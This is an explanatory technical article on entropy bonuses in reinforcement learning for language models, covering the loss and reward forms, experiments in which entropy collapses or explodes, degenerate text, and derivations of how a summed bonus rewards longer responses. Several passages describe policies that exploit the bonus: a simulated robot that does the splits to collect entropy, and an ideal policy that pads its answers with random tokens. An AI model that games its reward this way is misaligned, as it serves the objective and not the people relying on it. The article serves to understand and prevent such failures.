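# Response length blow-up and degenerate text from large entropy bonuses in language-model reinforcement learning

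## How an entropy bonus enters language-model training

An entropy bonus is a term in the reinforcement-learning objective that rewards a model for staying uncertain about its next action, which for a language model is the next token. Developers use the bonus to keep the model trying different answers while the rest of training pushes it towards answers that score well. The entropy coefficient sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. When the coefficient is too large, uncertainty can keep rising, responses can grow towards the maximum length, and the text can stop making sense.

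### Training by reward

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software draws one and appends it. In reinforcement learning, the rule that turns the text so far into probabilities is called the policy. The vocabulary includes an end token, which stops the response when the software draws it. Because the end token may never be drawn, developers also set a token limit, and the software cuts off any response that reaches it.

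A task reward then scores the finished response. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, used for the Skywork-OR1 family of mathematics and programming models. An automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A response that hits the token limit also gets 0, because it has no final answer to check.

A raw score is a poor guide by itself, since a 1 on an easy problem is no achievement. Training therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, takes its expectation from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $M$ responses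 and computes for each response $j$

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_M)}.$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler.

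If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group carries no information about the task. An entropy bonus would still act on such a group, so it would have more weight in the batch. For that reason, He and colleagues removed these groups.

### Token entropy

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty at one position. If $s_t$ is the text before position $t$, $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ the probability of token $a$, and $V$ the vocabulary, then

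$$H_t = -\sum_{a \in V} \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "but" 0.2 and "then" 0.1, their contributions are 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats. "Then" contributes almost as much as "so", though it is only a seventh as likely. The entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, 0.20 nats for a 95-to-5 split between two tokens, and 0.69 nats for an even split.

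That last figure is roughly the entropy of reasoning models during training. He and colleagues set a target entropy of 0.2 and tried to keep the model from falling below it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pre-training, describes a search agent that started at 0.188. These figures are averages over token positions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages the token entropy over each response, then over responses and prompts. An average of 0.2 can therefore occur when nine-tenths of positions have zero entropy and the remaining tenth have 2 nats each.

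Entropy is highest when the model chooses uniformly from its whole vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 152,064 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 152,064 = 11.93 nats. In a healthy run, entropy stays below a fiftieth of that maximum. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that typically fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. The rest make up the vocabulary tail.

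### Why anyone adds a bonus

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy by default. Each update raises the probability of tokens from successful responses, so the model samples them more often, and the next update raises their probability again. *What Broke & Why* reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 training steps in the search agent's run. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the training objective and finds it stronger in GRPO than in two related methods, DAPO and GSPO.

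Training is meant to cause some of this fall, since a model that has learned to solve a problem should be less uncertain about how to begin. The fall becomes a concern when it happens before the model has found the better solutions. Under GRPO, sixteen nearly identical responses get identical scores, so the advantages vanish and learning stops. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved a more general result for an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. In that model, the size of the task-reward gradient, the signal that training follows, is at most twice the entropy summed over the response, so the gradient is zero when entropy is zero. This is only an upper bound, so high entropy does not guarantee a useful signal.

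When He and colleagues made two or four updates per batch of sampled responses, instead of the one in their baseline, entropy dropped to very small values within a few training steps and test scores no longer improved consistently. In an earlier pair of runs with an entropy bonus, a coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy higher and gave better test scores than a coefficient of 0.001. So there is a reasonable case for some form of entropy control.

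The entropy bonus long predates its use on language models. Shen traces it to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the algorithm A3C, added the policy's entropy to the objective with a weight $\beta$ and reported better exploration, because the term discouraged the policy from settling too early on a poor but fixed way of acting. PPO and SAC, two later standard algorithms, kept the idea. These algorithms were mainly used in games and robotics, where an agent picks from a short list of moves or sets a few motors. Shen estimates that classic control and games typically have hundreds of actions, while a language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 100 actions, entropy cannot exceed 4.6 nats, however large the bonus.

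Researchers use the word "collapse" inconsistently. He and colleagues write that larger coefficients make entropy rise sharply and bring on "model collapse", while with the smallest one entropy "still collapses" towards zero. Hu and colleagues define entropy collapse as a sharp early drop, but also apply the term to a plot in which a bonus drives the policy up to the uniform distribution. *What Broke & Why* uses clearer terms, with "entropy collapse" for a fall of token entropy towards zero, after which sampled responses are nearly identical, and "entropy explosion" for an uncontrolled rise.

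### Loss form and reward form

Training can include entropy in two ways, which are not equivalent. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) compare them in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, calling one "naive" and the other "proper".

The naive version is the loss-form bonus. The training software takes responses that the model has already produced, computes the token entropy at each position and adds it, times the coefficient $\alpha$, to the training loss (with a minus sign, since training minimises the loss). At position $t$, where the model produced token $a_t$, the update direction is

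$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,A_t \;+\; \alpha\,\nabla H_t .$$

The first part makes the sampled token more or less likely according to its advantage. The second flattens the distribution at that position only. The advantage $A_t$ comes from the task reward alone, so an early token gets no credit for uncertainty that appears later in the response.

The proper version is the reward-form bonus. Entropy becomes part of the reward, and the policy maximises the expected value of $r + \alpha \sum_t H_t$. The update direction gains a term:

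$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big(A_t + \alpha \sum_{u>t} H_u\Big) \;+\; \alpha\,\nabla H_t .$$

Each token now also gets credit for all the entropy that comes after it. Entropy at earlier positions drops out because the choice of $a_t$ cannot affect it, so its contribution averages to zero.

Suppose that at some position "thus" and "alternatively" are equally likely, that both lead to equally good answers, and that exactly ten more tokens follow either one. The tokens after "thus" have 0.1 nats of entropy each, 1 nat in total, while those after "alternatively" have 0.5 each, 5 nats in total. A loss-form bonus does not favour either word; it only flattens the distribution at each position. A reward-form bonus with $\alpha = 0.01$ adds 0.05 to the reward for "alternatively" and 0.01 to the reward for "thus", so training shifts probability towards the word that leads into uncertain text.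 The choice between ending the response and continuing works the same way, so the form of the bonus can affect length.

The difference looked minor on Atari games, where Schulman and colleagues ran both forms with a coefficient of 0.01. The proper form did as well as the naive one, or possibly better. They had not retuned any settings for the proper form, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the naive one.

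For a language model, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give a clear example of the reward form. They trained models to summarise posts, with a learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for summary $y$ of post $x$, and started from the reward

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The last term in this formula estimates the entropy summed over the response from a single sample. This is because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the negative log-probability of a sampled token equals, on average, the token entropy at that position. Çağatan and Akgün stress that they changed the reward rather than adding a term to the loss. They implemented the change the way developers commonly implement a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

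Skywork-OR1 has the loss form. The loss that He and colleagues minimise at training step $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{ij}^t A_{ij}^t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{ij}^t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{ij}^t\big) + \alpha_k H_{ij}^t(\theta)\Big\}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $i$ runs over prompts, $j$ over the responses to each prompt and $t$ over the tokens of each response, while $T_k$ is the number of tokens in the whole batch. The ratio $\rho$ compares a token's probability under the model now with its probability when the model produced the response. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. None of this touches the entropy term, which is simply the token entropy at each sampled position times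 the coefficient $\alpha_k$. The coefficient has a step index because an adaptive controller changes it during training. The advantage contains only the 0-or-1 task reward, and that is what makes this a loss-form bonus. (As printed, the equation closes the sum over $t$ before the entropy term. The term carries the index $t$, so it has to belong inside.)

A paper's formula does not always show which form of the bonus its code uses. Shen defines the regularised objective as task reward plus entropy summed over the response, and the exact gradient of this objective gives the reward form. The paper's training objective, however, evaluates entropy at positions drawn from a fixed earlier copy of the policy. Gradients cannot pass through that copy to earlier token choices, so training actually uses the loss form.

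### Sum or average

Papers also differ in what they divide the entropy by. Take a batch of two responses, one of 100 tokens averaging 0.2 nats and one of 900 tokens averaging 0.4. Before the coefficient, their contributions are:

| Convention | 100 tokens at 0.2 nats | 900 tokens at 0.4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over the response | 20 | 360 |
| Divided by the response's own length | 0.2 | 0.4 |
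| Divided by all tokens in the batch | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Shen writes the entropy bonus as a sum over the response's tokens, as do Hu and colleagues. Çağatan and Akgün start from the same sum but divide it by response length in the reward they train with, to keep the bonus comparable between short and long responses. The original GRPO also divides its task term by response length, which gives a token in a 100-token response nine times the weight of a token in a 900-token one. He and colleagues removed that division because it introduces bias, and instead averaged over all tokens in the batch so that every token has the same weight.

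In the reward form, the size of the bonus depends heavily on whether entropy is summed over tokens or divided by response length. With a coefficient of 0.005 and a response of 8,000 tokens averaging 0.2 nats each, the bonus is 8 if summed and 0.001 if divided by length, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which convention each uses. The choice matters less in the loss form, provided that the task and entropy terms share the same divisor, because the ratio between them at each token then stays the same.

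## What training runs with entropy bonuses have shown

The most direct test of an entropy bonus is to vary only its coefficient. He et al. trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with five constant coefficients, and none kept entropy steady.

### How much the coefficient matters

For the test, He and colleagues started with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B after its first stage of training, which limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and raised the limit to about 16,000. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the software used them to update the model twice.

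With coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. Entropy rose faster with larger coefficients. With 0.0001, the bonus was too weak to keep entropy from falling towards zero. A workable value may lie in the untested range between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

A coefficient of 0.005 broke this model, although it had given better test scores than 0.001 in the preliminary runs. The training data may explain part of the difference. In another pair of runs, both with a coefficient of 0.001, He and colleagues changed only the dataset. Both datasets contained mathematics problems, but entropy fell steadily on the original one and rose consistently on the new one.

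Chance could have played a part, since there was only one run per dataset. But *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, describes the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model was trained on mathematics alone, but exploded with the same coefficient when it was trained on both mathematics and programming.

*What Broke & Why* suggests that this sensitivity arises because a constant coefficient pushes entropy up with a fixed force, while the task reward pushes it down with a force that changes during training. The force from the task reward plausibly depends on the problems too, since it comes from raising the probability of responses that succeeded. The dataset experiments fit this account, but they show only the net change in entropy, not the two forces separately.

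Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 problems with a token limit of 4,096. Without a bonus, entropy collapsed. A coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, but doubling it to 0.002 made entropy climb continuously in the later part of training. A coefficient of −0.001, which penalises entropy, made the collapse worse.

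The same base model failed much sooner in an experiment in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its entropy exploded at step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005, but did not explode with 0.001.

Two groups found 0.001 tolerable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while half that value eventually broke the Skywork model. The token limit in the Skywork test was four times as high as in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, which may have contributed. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the limit, however, because the Skywork model had already been through a stage of reinforcement learning, the problems were different, and the papers do not all average entropy in the same way.

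The book *What Broke & Why* draws the stronger conclusion that no constant bonus is stable. In versions 2 and 3 of its 4-billion-parameter search agent, a small bonus let entropy collapse and a large one made it explode. Two runs are weak evidence for such a general claim. The runs with a coefficient of 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B count against it, although they show only that this coefficient was acceptable for as long as training lasted.

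### Delayed failures

A run can appear stable for many steps before it fails. Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, with a constant entropy coefficient of 0.002 and a token limit of 3,072. Entropy held steady at first but began to fluctuate drastically after about step 175, and the test score stopped improving at around the same point.

The fluctuations may not have caused that plateau, because the comparison run without a bonus levelled off at about the same time, when it had little entropy left. Before then, the bonus had helped, as the run with it reached the comparison run's best score in 49 GPU-hours rather than 57.

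*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes a failure that came much later in training. In a GRPO run with an entropy bonus, entropy rose and then spiked after step 1,500. The underlying setup already had a higher upper clipping limit, which gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, so the bonus was not the only part of the method that could have kept entropy high.

These step counts come from different models and batch sizes, so the differences between them mean little. But they do show that a few hundred steps without problems are weak evidence that a coefficient is safe. The preliminary Skywork result is also harder to interpret for this reason, because the coefficient of 0.005 may have suited that run's data, or training may have ended before problems appeared.

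### Effects on accuracy

Even when an entropy bonus does not ruin the model, it tends to improve accuracy only slightly. Shen compared GRPO with and without a constant bonus on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.2% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. A 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with a token limit of 7,168, averaged 62.5% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. Jiang and colleagues found a similarly small difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 44.5% over five benchmarks with a plain bonus and 44.2% without one.

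Shen's figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, the saved copy of the model with the highest average test score. They are a fair measure of what a developer could have kept, but they leave out any later damage, so a run can have a respectable benchmark score even if the model got worse afterward.

The most extreme rise in entropy was in a run by Hu and colleagues with a coefficient of 0.05, five times the largest value in the Skywork test. The policy reached the uniform distribution, where entropy is at its maximum. The exponential of entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. That number is 1.2 at an entropy of 0.2 nats, about 7 at 2 nats, and the size of the whole vocabulary at the uniform distribution.

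In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues measured how an entropy bonus affected the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition. The model scored 54.58% before this training, 57.92% after training without a bonus, and 53.23% after training with a bonus over the full vocabulary.

That comparison needs some caution, because one problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hu and colleagues say they scored eight attempts at each problem, so a result can only change in steps of 0.42 points. The score of 53.23% does not fall on one of those steps, although the other two scores do, so it may come from a different number of attempts.

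Accuracy does not always fall when entropy explodes. In another experiment, Shen compared a constant coefficient with one that changed during training. Both runs used a modified bonus that ignored the least probable part of the vocabulary. With the constant coefficient, entropy exploded midway through training and responses became longer, but the two runs had similar test scores. The constant-coefficient model could still solve problems, so it must have been far from choosing tokens uniformly.

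Entropy bonuses can also do serious damage when responses are short. In *TRE* (2026), a paper on a restricted form of the bonus, a coefficient of 0.01 caused a 30% drop on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with responses limited to 32 tokens.

### Repetition, random tokens and mixed languages

"Degenerate text" can mean a response that repeats itself or one that consists of random tokens, and the two have opposite effects on entropy. If a model has already written the same sentence five times, it can usually predict the next word of the sixth copy with near certainty, so token entropy is close to zero. In random text, many tokens are likely at every position, which produces the high entropy that an entropy bonus rewards.

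Jiang and colleagues give the most detailed description of the generated text. They took the model from step 40 of their run with a coefficient of 0.005, when its entropy had exploded, and compared its response to an AIME 2024 problem with the original model's response.

The original model put nearly all its probability for the first token on a small group of sensible options. After training with the bonus, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked at the top. The rest of the response changed from coherent solution steps to what Jiang and colleagues call "largely meaningless token sequences".

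In the original model, only a small fraction of positions in the response had high entropy, often words such as "To", "Once" and "Then", where the reasoning could take a new direction. In the damaged model, entropy was high at nearly every position, including those where grammar or arithmetic should have left little choice of next token.

This is good evidence that a large bonus can produce random-token text. The detailed comparison covers only one problem and one damaged model, with further cases in an appendix, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. *What Broke & Why* gives a second, less detailed account, in which a large bonus reduced the search agent's output to "incoherent noise". The book's entropy curves for the agent are interpolated between logged values, so they cannot establish how quickly the breakdown happened.

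Shen, by contrast, reports that the longer responses contained "repeated reasoning patterns" in the experiment where entropy blew up but test scores held steady. If the model had simply been copying the same sentence, its token entropy should have fallen. More likely, it kept revisiting steps or trying similar arguments in different words, which would lengthen the responses while keeping the exact wording hard to predict.

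Measurements of n-gram diversity by Jin and colleagues support this reading. The measure is higher when a model's responses reuse fewer short sequences of words. Across their four coefficient settings, diversity had an average correlation of 0.87 with entropy, so rising entropy went with less verbatim repetition. But the measure cannot distinguish useful variety from nonsense, and a string of random tokens would score very well.

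The evidence for mixed-language output is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues describe meaningless tokens, Shen describes repeated reasoning, and *What Broke & Why* describes noise, but none of these descriptions mentions mixed languages.

Qwen's vocabulary contains tokens from many languages, so a model that chooses uniformly from it will almost certainly mix languages. The run in which Hu and colleagues reached the uniform distribution should therefore have produced mixed-language text, although this is an inference from the vocabulary. The inference does not extend to milder failures, because a model can also have unusually high entropy when it is choosing among several reasonable English words. The experiments do not establish whether language mixing is common, or whether it appears early enough to warn developers that a run is about to fail.

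### Which runs measured response length

Most of the evidence about entropy bonuses concerns entropy itself. The table lists the main evidence from each experiment.

| Experiment | Coefficient | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, five coefficients | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Entropy collapse at the lowest value, explosion at the other four | Entropy, accuracy |
| He and colleagues, two datasets | 0.001 | Entropy fell on one dataset and rose on the other | Entropy |
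| *Magistral*, two datasets | The same in both runs | Entropy fell on mathematics and exploded on mathematics with programming | Entropy |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.002 | The lower value eased entropy collapse; the higher one caused a late rise | Entropy, n-gram diversity |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.005 | Entropy exploded at step 40 | Entropy, token probabilities, text |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.05 | The policy reached the uniform distribution | Entropy |
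| Shen, standard bonus | 0.002 | Entropy fluctuated drastically after about step 175 | Entropy, accuracy, length |
| Shen, modified bonus | Constant | Entropy blew up midway through training | Entropy, accuracy, length |

Response length is part of the main evidence only in Shen's two experiments. With the standard bonus, responses became slightly longer in the middle and later parts of training. Shen calls this increase "relatively mild" and saw no major loss of efficiency, even though entropy fluctuated drastically. With the modified bonus, entropy and response length blew up together.

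This is limited evidence that a large entropy bonus drives responses towards the token limit. The Skywork test has the widest range of coefficients and four clear failures, but He and colleagues plotted only its entropy and accuracy. A response can become meaningless without becoming longer, so the curves can't be used to tell how many responses reached the limit.

Length curves for the Skywork test would also need a comparison run without a bonus, because some growth in length after the token limit is raised is part of healthy training. The first stage of training had cut the model's average response on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. In a related experiment with an adaptive coefficient, He and colleagues raised the limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and both response length and accuracy immediately began to rise.

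## The view that a summed bonus pays for length

In theory, an entropy bonus should increase response length, but few experiments have measured it. If each token gets a reward for its entropy and the reward is added up over the response, a longer response gets a larger total. Training would then favour responses that continue after reaching the answer, or that never reach one.

### What each extra token earns

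Suppose that a response of $T$ tokens earns

$$r + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t ,$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\alpha$ the entropy coefficient and $H_t$ the token entropy at position $t$. Entropy is never negative, so extra tokens can add to the sum but cannot reduce it. With a coefficient of 0.005 and an average of 0.2 nats, both in line with the runs described above, each token adds 0.001 to the reward. A response of 10,000 tokens then earns a bonus of 10, while a correct answer earns 1. An extra 1,000 tokens are worth as much as getting the answer right.

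The incentive for length grows with entropy. At 11.93 nats, the maximum for Qwen2.5-7B, each token adds 0.06, so 17 tokens earn slightly more than a correct answer. Responses that reach the token limit usually get a task reward of 0, but this penalty is too weak to remove the incentive. At 0.2 nats per token, a correct 1,000-token response earns a total of 2, while an 8,000-token response with no answer earns 8.

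A smaller coefficient weakens the incentive without removing it. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a response of 10,000 tokens gets a bonus of 0.2, which cannot make up for a wrong answer. But if two correct responses have the same entropy per token, the longer one still scores higher.

Çağatan and Akgün write that the entropy term "can be trivially increased by producing longer responses". They contrast it with a KL penalty, where the reference model counteracts the effect of length. An entropy term has no reference model, so nothing in it discourages verbosity.

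### The same incentive in simulated robots

Agents in control tasks have learned to exploit this incentive. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studies SAC, which includes entropy in the reward. An agent earns entropy at each step until the episode ends, so it can earn more by prolonging the episode. Yu, Zhang and Xu call this effect "reward inflation".

Yu and colleagues' simplest task is a row of five positions. The agent starts on the left, loses 0.05 at each step, and can end the episode early only by reaching the far right, so it should go straight there. With a coefficient of 0.2, however, an untrained agent that moves at random earns about 0.14 per step from entropy, for a net gain of 0.09. They ran this task nine times with a constant coefficient, and the agent made hardly any progress.

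They then changed the task so that reaching the far right no longer ended the episode. The agent now received an entropy bonus at every step, wherever it was, and SAC with an adjustable coefficient learned the task. The same version of SAC also learned the original task eventually, but needed more training. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the ability to end the episode made the task harder to learn.

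In a more elaborate task, a two-legged robot had to walk to a distant goal, with a penalty of 100 for falling. One agent learned to do the splits and stay there, which kept it from falling but got it no closer to the goal. It collected the entropy bonus until the time limit of 1,600 steps.

A language model faces the same choice at every token, because the end token is one of its options. Token entropy is never negative, so a summed bonus never encourages the model to stop, whereas it encourages the robot to finish early when the entropy of its continuous actions is negative.

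### How later entropy affects the choice to stop

The calculations so far compare finished responses. The effect on individual choices follows from the gradient of the summed entropy, which Shen derives as Lemma 1. In the notation used here, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{u \ge t} \log \pi(a_u \mid s_u)\Big].$$

The surprise of the token at position $u$ is $-\log \pi(a_u \mid s_u)$. It is large for an unlikely token, and its average at a given position is the token entropy. In the lemma, the credit for each token is its own surprise plus the total surprise of the tokens after it.

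The proof starts from the fact that $\mathcal{H}$ is the average total surprise of a response. A change in the model's parameters affects that average by changing both how surprising each response is and how often the model produces it. The first effect averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to 1. The second gives every token credit for the surprise of the whole response, but surprise from before the token drops out, as in the earlier formula for the reward form.

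The end token has nothing after it, so it gets credit only for its own surprise. Suppose a model has finished its answer and gives the end token and "Wait" a probability of 0.5 each. Both choices have a surprise of 0.69 nats. If "Wait" leads to another 500 tokens averaging 0.2 nats each, it also gets credit for 100 nats of later entropy. With a coefficient of 0.005, that is a bonus of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer, even if the 500 tokens only repeat a check the model has already made.

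A loss-form bonus drops this credit and keeps only the flattening at the current position, the part of the gradient in which $u = t$. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, calling the flattening part the "instantaneous gradient term" and the credit for later entropy the "trajectory-shift term". It leaves the trajectory-shift term out of its analysis, on the grounds that the local shape of the distribution matters most for preventing entropy collapse. That may be reasonable for entropy collapse, but the omitted term rewards length.

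A loss-form bonus can still change the probability of stopping. If the end token has a probability of 0.95 and "Wait" has 0.05, flattening the distribution makes the end token less likely, and if the probabilities are reversed, it makes the end token more likely. The amount of text that would follow "Wait" has no effect in either case.

Yu and colleagues tested a version of SAC, which they call SACLite, that removes entropy from the reward and keeps it only in the step that updates the policy. SACLite solved the five-position task with the same constant coefficient at which standard SAC had failed. On the walking task, the agent trained with SACLite soon stopped doing the splits.

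The strict argument that the bonus rewards length therefore applies only to the reward form. Skywork-OR1 and Shen's experiments used the loss form, and *TRE* also defines its bonus as a separate loss at each step. If responses grew longer in those runs, direct credit for later entropy was not the cause. The responses' loss of coherence also needs another explanation, such as probability moving into the vocabulary tail.

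### A model with three tokens

A toy model, derived here and not taken from published work, illustrates the difference between the two forms. Its vocabulary contains only A, B and the end token. The software cuts off a response after three letters, and there is no task reward, so training only maximises entropy.

The model can produce 15 responses: the empty one, two with one letter, four with two letters and eight with three. A reward-form bonus maximises the entropy of the whole response, which is highest when all 15 are equally likely. Wang and colleagues prove that this entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies, provided that short responses are padded to a fixed length.

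The probability of stopping follows by working backwards. Schulman and colleagues show that, under a reward-form bonus, the best policy gives each choice a weight that grows exponentially with the reward and entropy that come after it. In the toy model, the weight is simply the number of ways in which the response can continue:

- After two letters, A, B and the end token each lead to exactly one response. Their weights are 1, 1 and 1, so the model stops with a probability of 1/3.
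- After one letter, A and B each leave three possible responses, while the end token leaves one. The weights are 3, 3 and 1, and the probability of stopping is 1/7.
- At the start, the weights are 7, 7 and 1, and the probability of stopping is 1/15.

A bonus that maximises each position's entropy separately, as the loss form does, makes A, B and the end token equally likely at every position.

| | Maximise summed entropy | Maximise entropy at each position |
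|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping at the start | 1/15 | 1/3 |
| Probability of stopping after one letter | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| Probability of stopping after two letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of responses with three letters | 8/15 (53%) | 8/27 (30%) |
| Average number of letters | 2.27 | 1.41 |
| Entropy of the whole response | 2.71 nats | 2.32 nats |

The summed bonus favors a policy with less entropy at the start because this leads to more later. The policy's first choice has 0.89 nats of entropy, compared with 1.10 nats for a uniform choice, because the policy mostly avoids the end token.

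### The same calculation with a full vocabulary

Changing the form of the bonus nearly doubles the share of responses that reach the length limit when the vocabulary has only three tokens, but the form hardly matters with a real vocabulary once the policy is uniform.

If all of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens are equally likely and one ends the response, the probability of continuing for 8,192 tokens is

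$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{152{,}064}\Big)^{8192} \approx 0.95 .$$

About 95% of responses reach the length limit, even though the model was never rewarded for writing more. The end token is only one of very many options, so without a limit the average response would be about 152,000 tokens long. Under a summed bonus, more than 99.99% of responses would reach the limit, because almost all possible responses have the maximum length.

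Response length is therefore weaker evidence that a summed bonus rewards length. If a run ends with nearly every response at the token limit, the bonus may have rewarded length, or it may only have flattened the distribution. Both would produce the same result in a run like that of Hu and colleagues, who drove the policy to the uniform distribution.

The calculation is much less informative about moderate rises in entropy, because the effect on length depends on the end token's probability, which average entropy does not determine. An entropy of 2 nats, for example, is equivalent to about seven equally likely tokens. If the end token were always one of the seven, responses would average seven steps, but if it were never among them, every response would run to the length limit.

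Çağatan and Akgün show that with a reward-form bonus that is not divided by length, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a particular correct response is $e^{200}$ times as likely as a particular wrong one. But every extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by about 152,000, so 17 extra tokens are enough to outweigh the effect of the task reward.

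If the checker reads only the final answer, the ideal policy would fill nearly the whole response with random tokens and then state the answer. Each token used for the answer loses 0.06 of entropy bonus, so stating the answer increases the total reward as long as the answer and the end token together take no more than 16 tokens. Ordinary training is unlikely to find that policy, since a model usually needs coherent reasoning to reach the answer. But the objective favors coherent text only where coherence helps earn the task reward.

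### What GRPO does to a reward-form bonus

GRPO can make even a tiny bonus powerful. This, too, is a derivation made here. Let $B_j$ be the summed entropy of response $j$, and suppose that all the responses in a group have the same task reward $r$. Their total rewards are $r + \alpha B_j$, and the GRPO advantages become

$$A_j = \frac{(r + \alpha B_j) - (r + \alpha \bar B)}{\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(B)} = \frac{B_j - \bar B}{\mathrm{std}(B)} .$$

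The task reward disappears in the subtraction, and the coefficient cancels in the division. Only differences in entropy remain.

If four correct responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each averages 0.2 nats of entropy per token, their summed entropies are 200, 400, 600 and 800 nats. This gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training then makes the longest response more likely and the shortest one less likely, and the effect is equally strong with a coefficient of 0.000005 or 0.005. The advantages are the same if all four responses are wrong.

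Groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong are common. Wang and colleagues trained a model using GRPO without an entropy bonus, sampling eight responses to each problem. Such groups made up 52% of problems in the first pass through the data and 62% by the fourth. With a reward-form bonus, these otherwise uninformative groups would push the model towards higher summed entropy at full strength.

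The coefficient does matter when task rewards differ within the group, because a small bonus adds little to the gap between right and wrong answers. The coefficient also cancels only if the bonus is added before GRPO standardises the rewards. If the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, an extremely small coefficient will weaken the incentive for longer responses.

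Developers can avoid the problem by removing groups in which every response has the same task reward, as He and colleagues did for Skywork-OR1. The filter must use the task reward alone, because the bonus makes the total rewards unequal.

Another solution is not to divide by the standard deviation. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* describes REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others without rescaling. In the example above, the longest response's advantage would fall from 2 to 0.002 if the coefficient were reduced from 0.005 to 0.000005. Çağatan and Akgün trained with RLOO, so this cancellation cannot explain their results.

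### Dividing by response length

If a summed bonus rewards length, the obvious fix is to reward average entropy instead of total entropy, since the total is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) makes the same point about a KL penalty, which becomes effectively stronger as responses get longer if it is summed over tokens. A summed penalty can therefore favour short responses, while a summed bonus has the opposite sign and favours long ones.

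Dividing the bonus by response length means that extra tokens no longer increase it automatically. With a coefficient of 0.005, the bonus can never exceed 0.06 at any length, so before GRPO rescales the rewards, it cannot outweigh the reward for a correct answer. In the toy model, average entropy is highest when all options are equally likely at every position. The share of responses that reach the length limit then falls from 8/15 to 8/27, the same as when training maximises entropy at each position separately.

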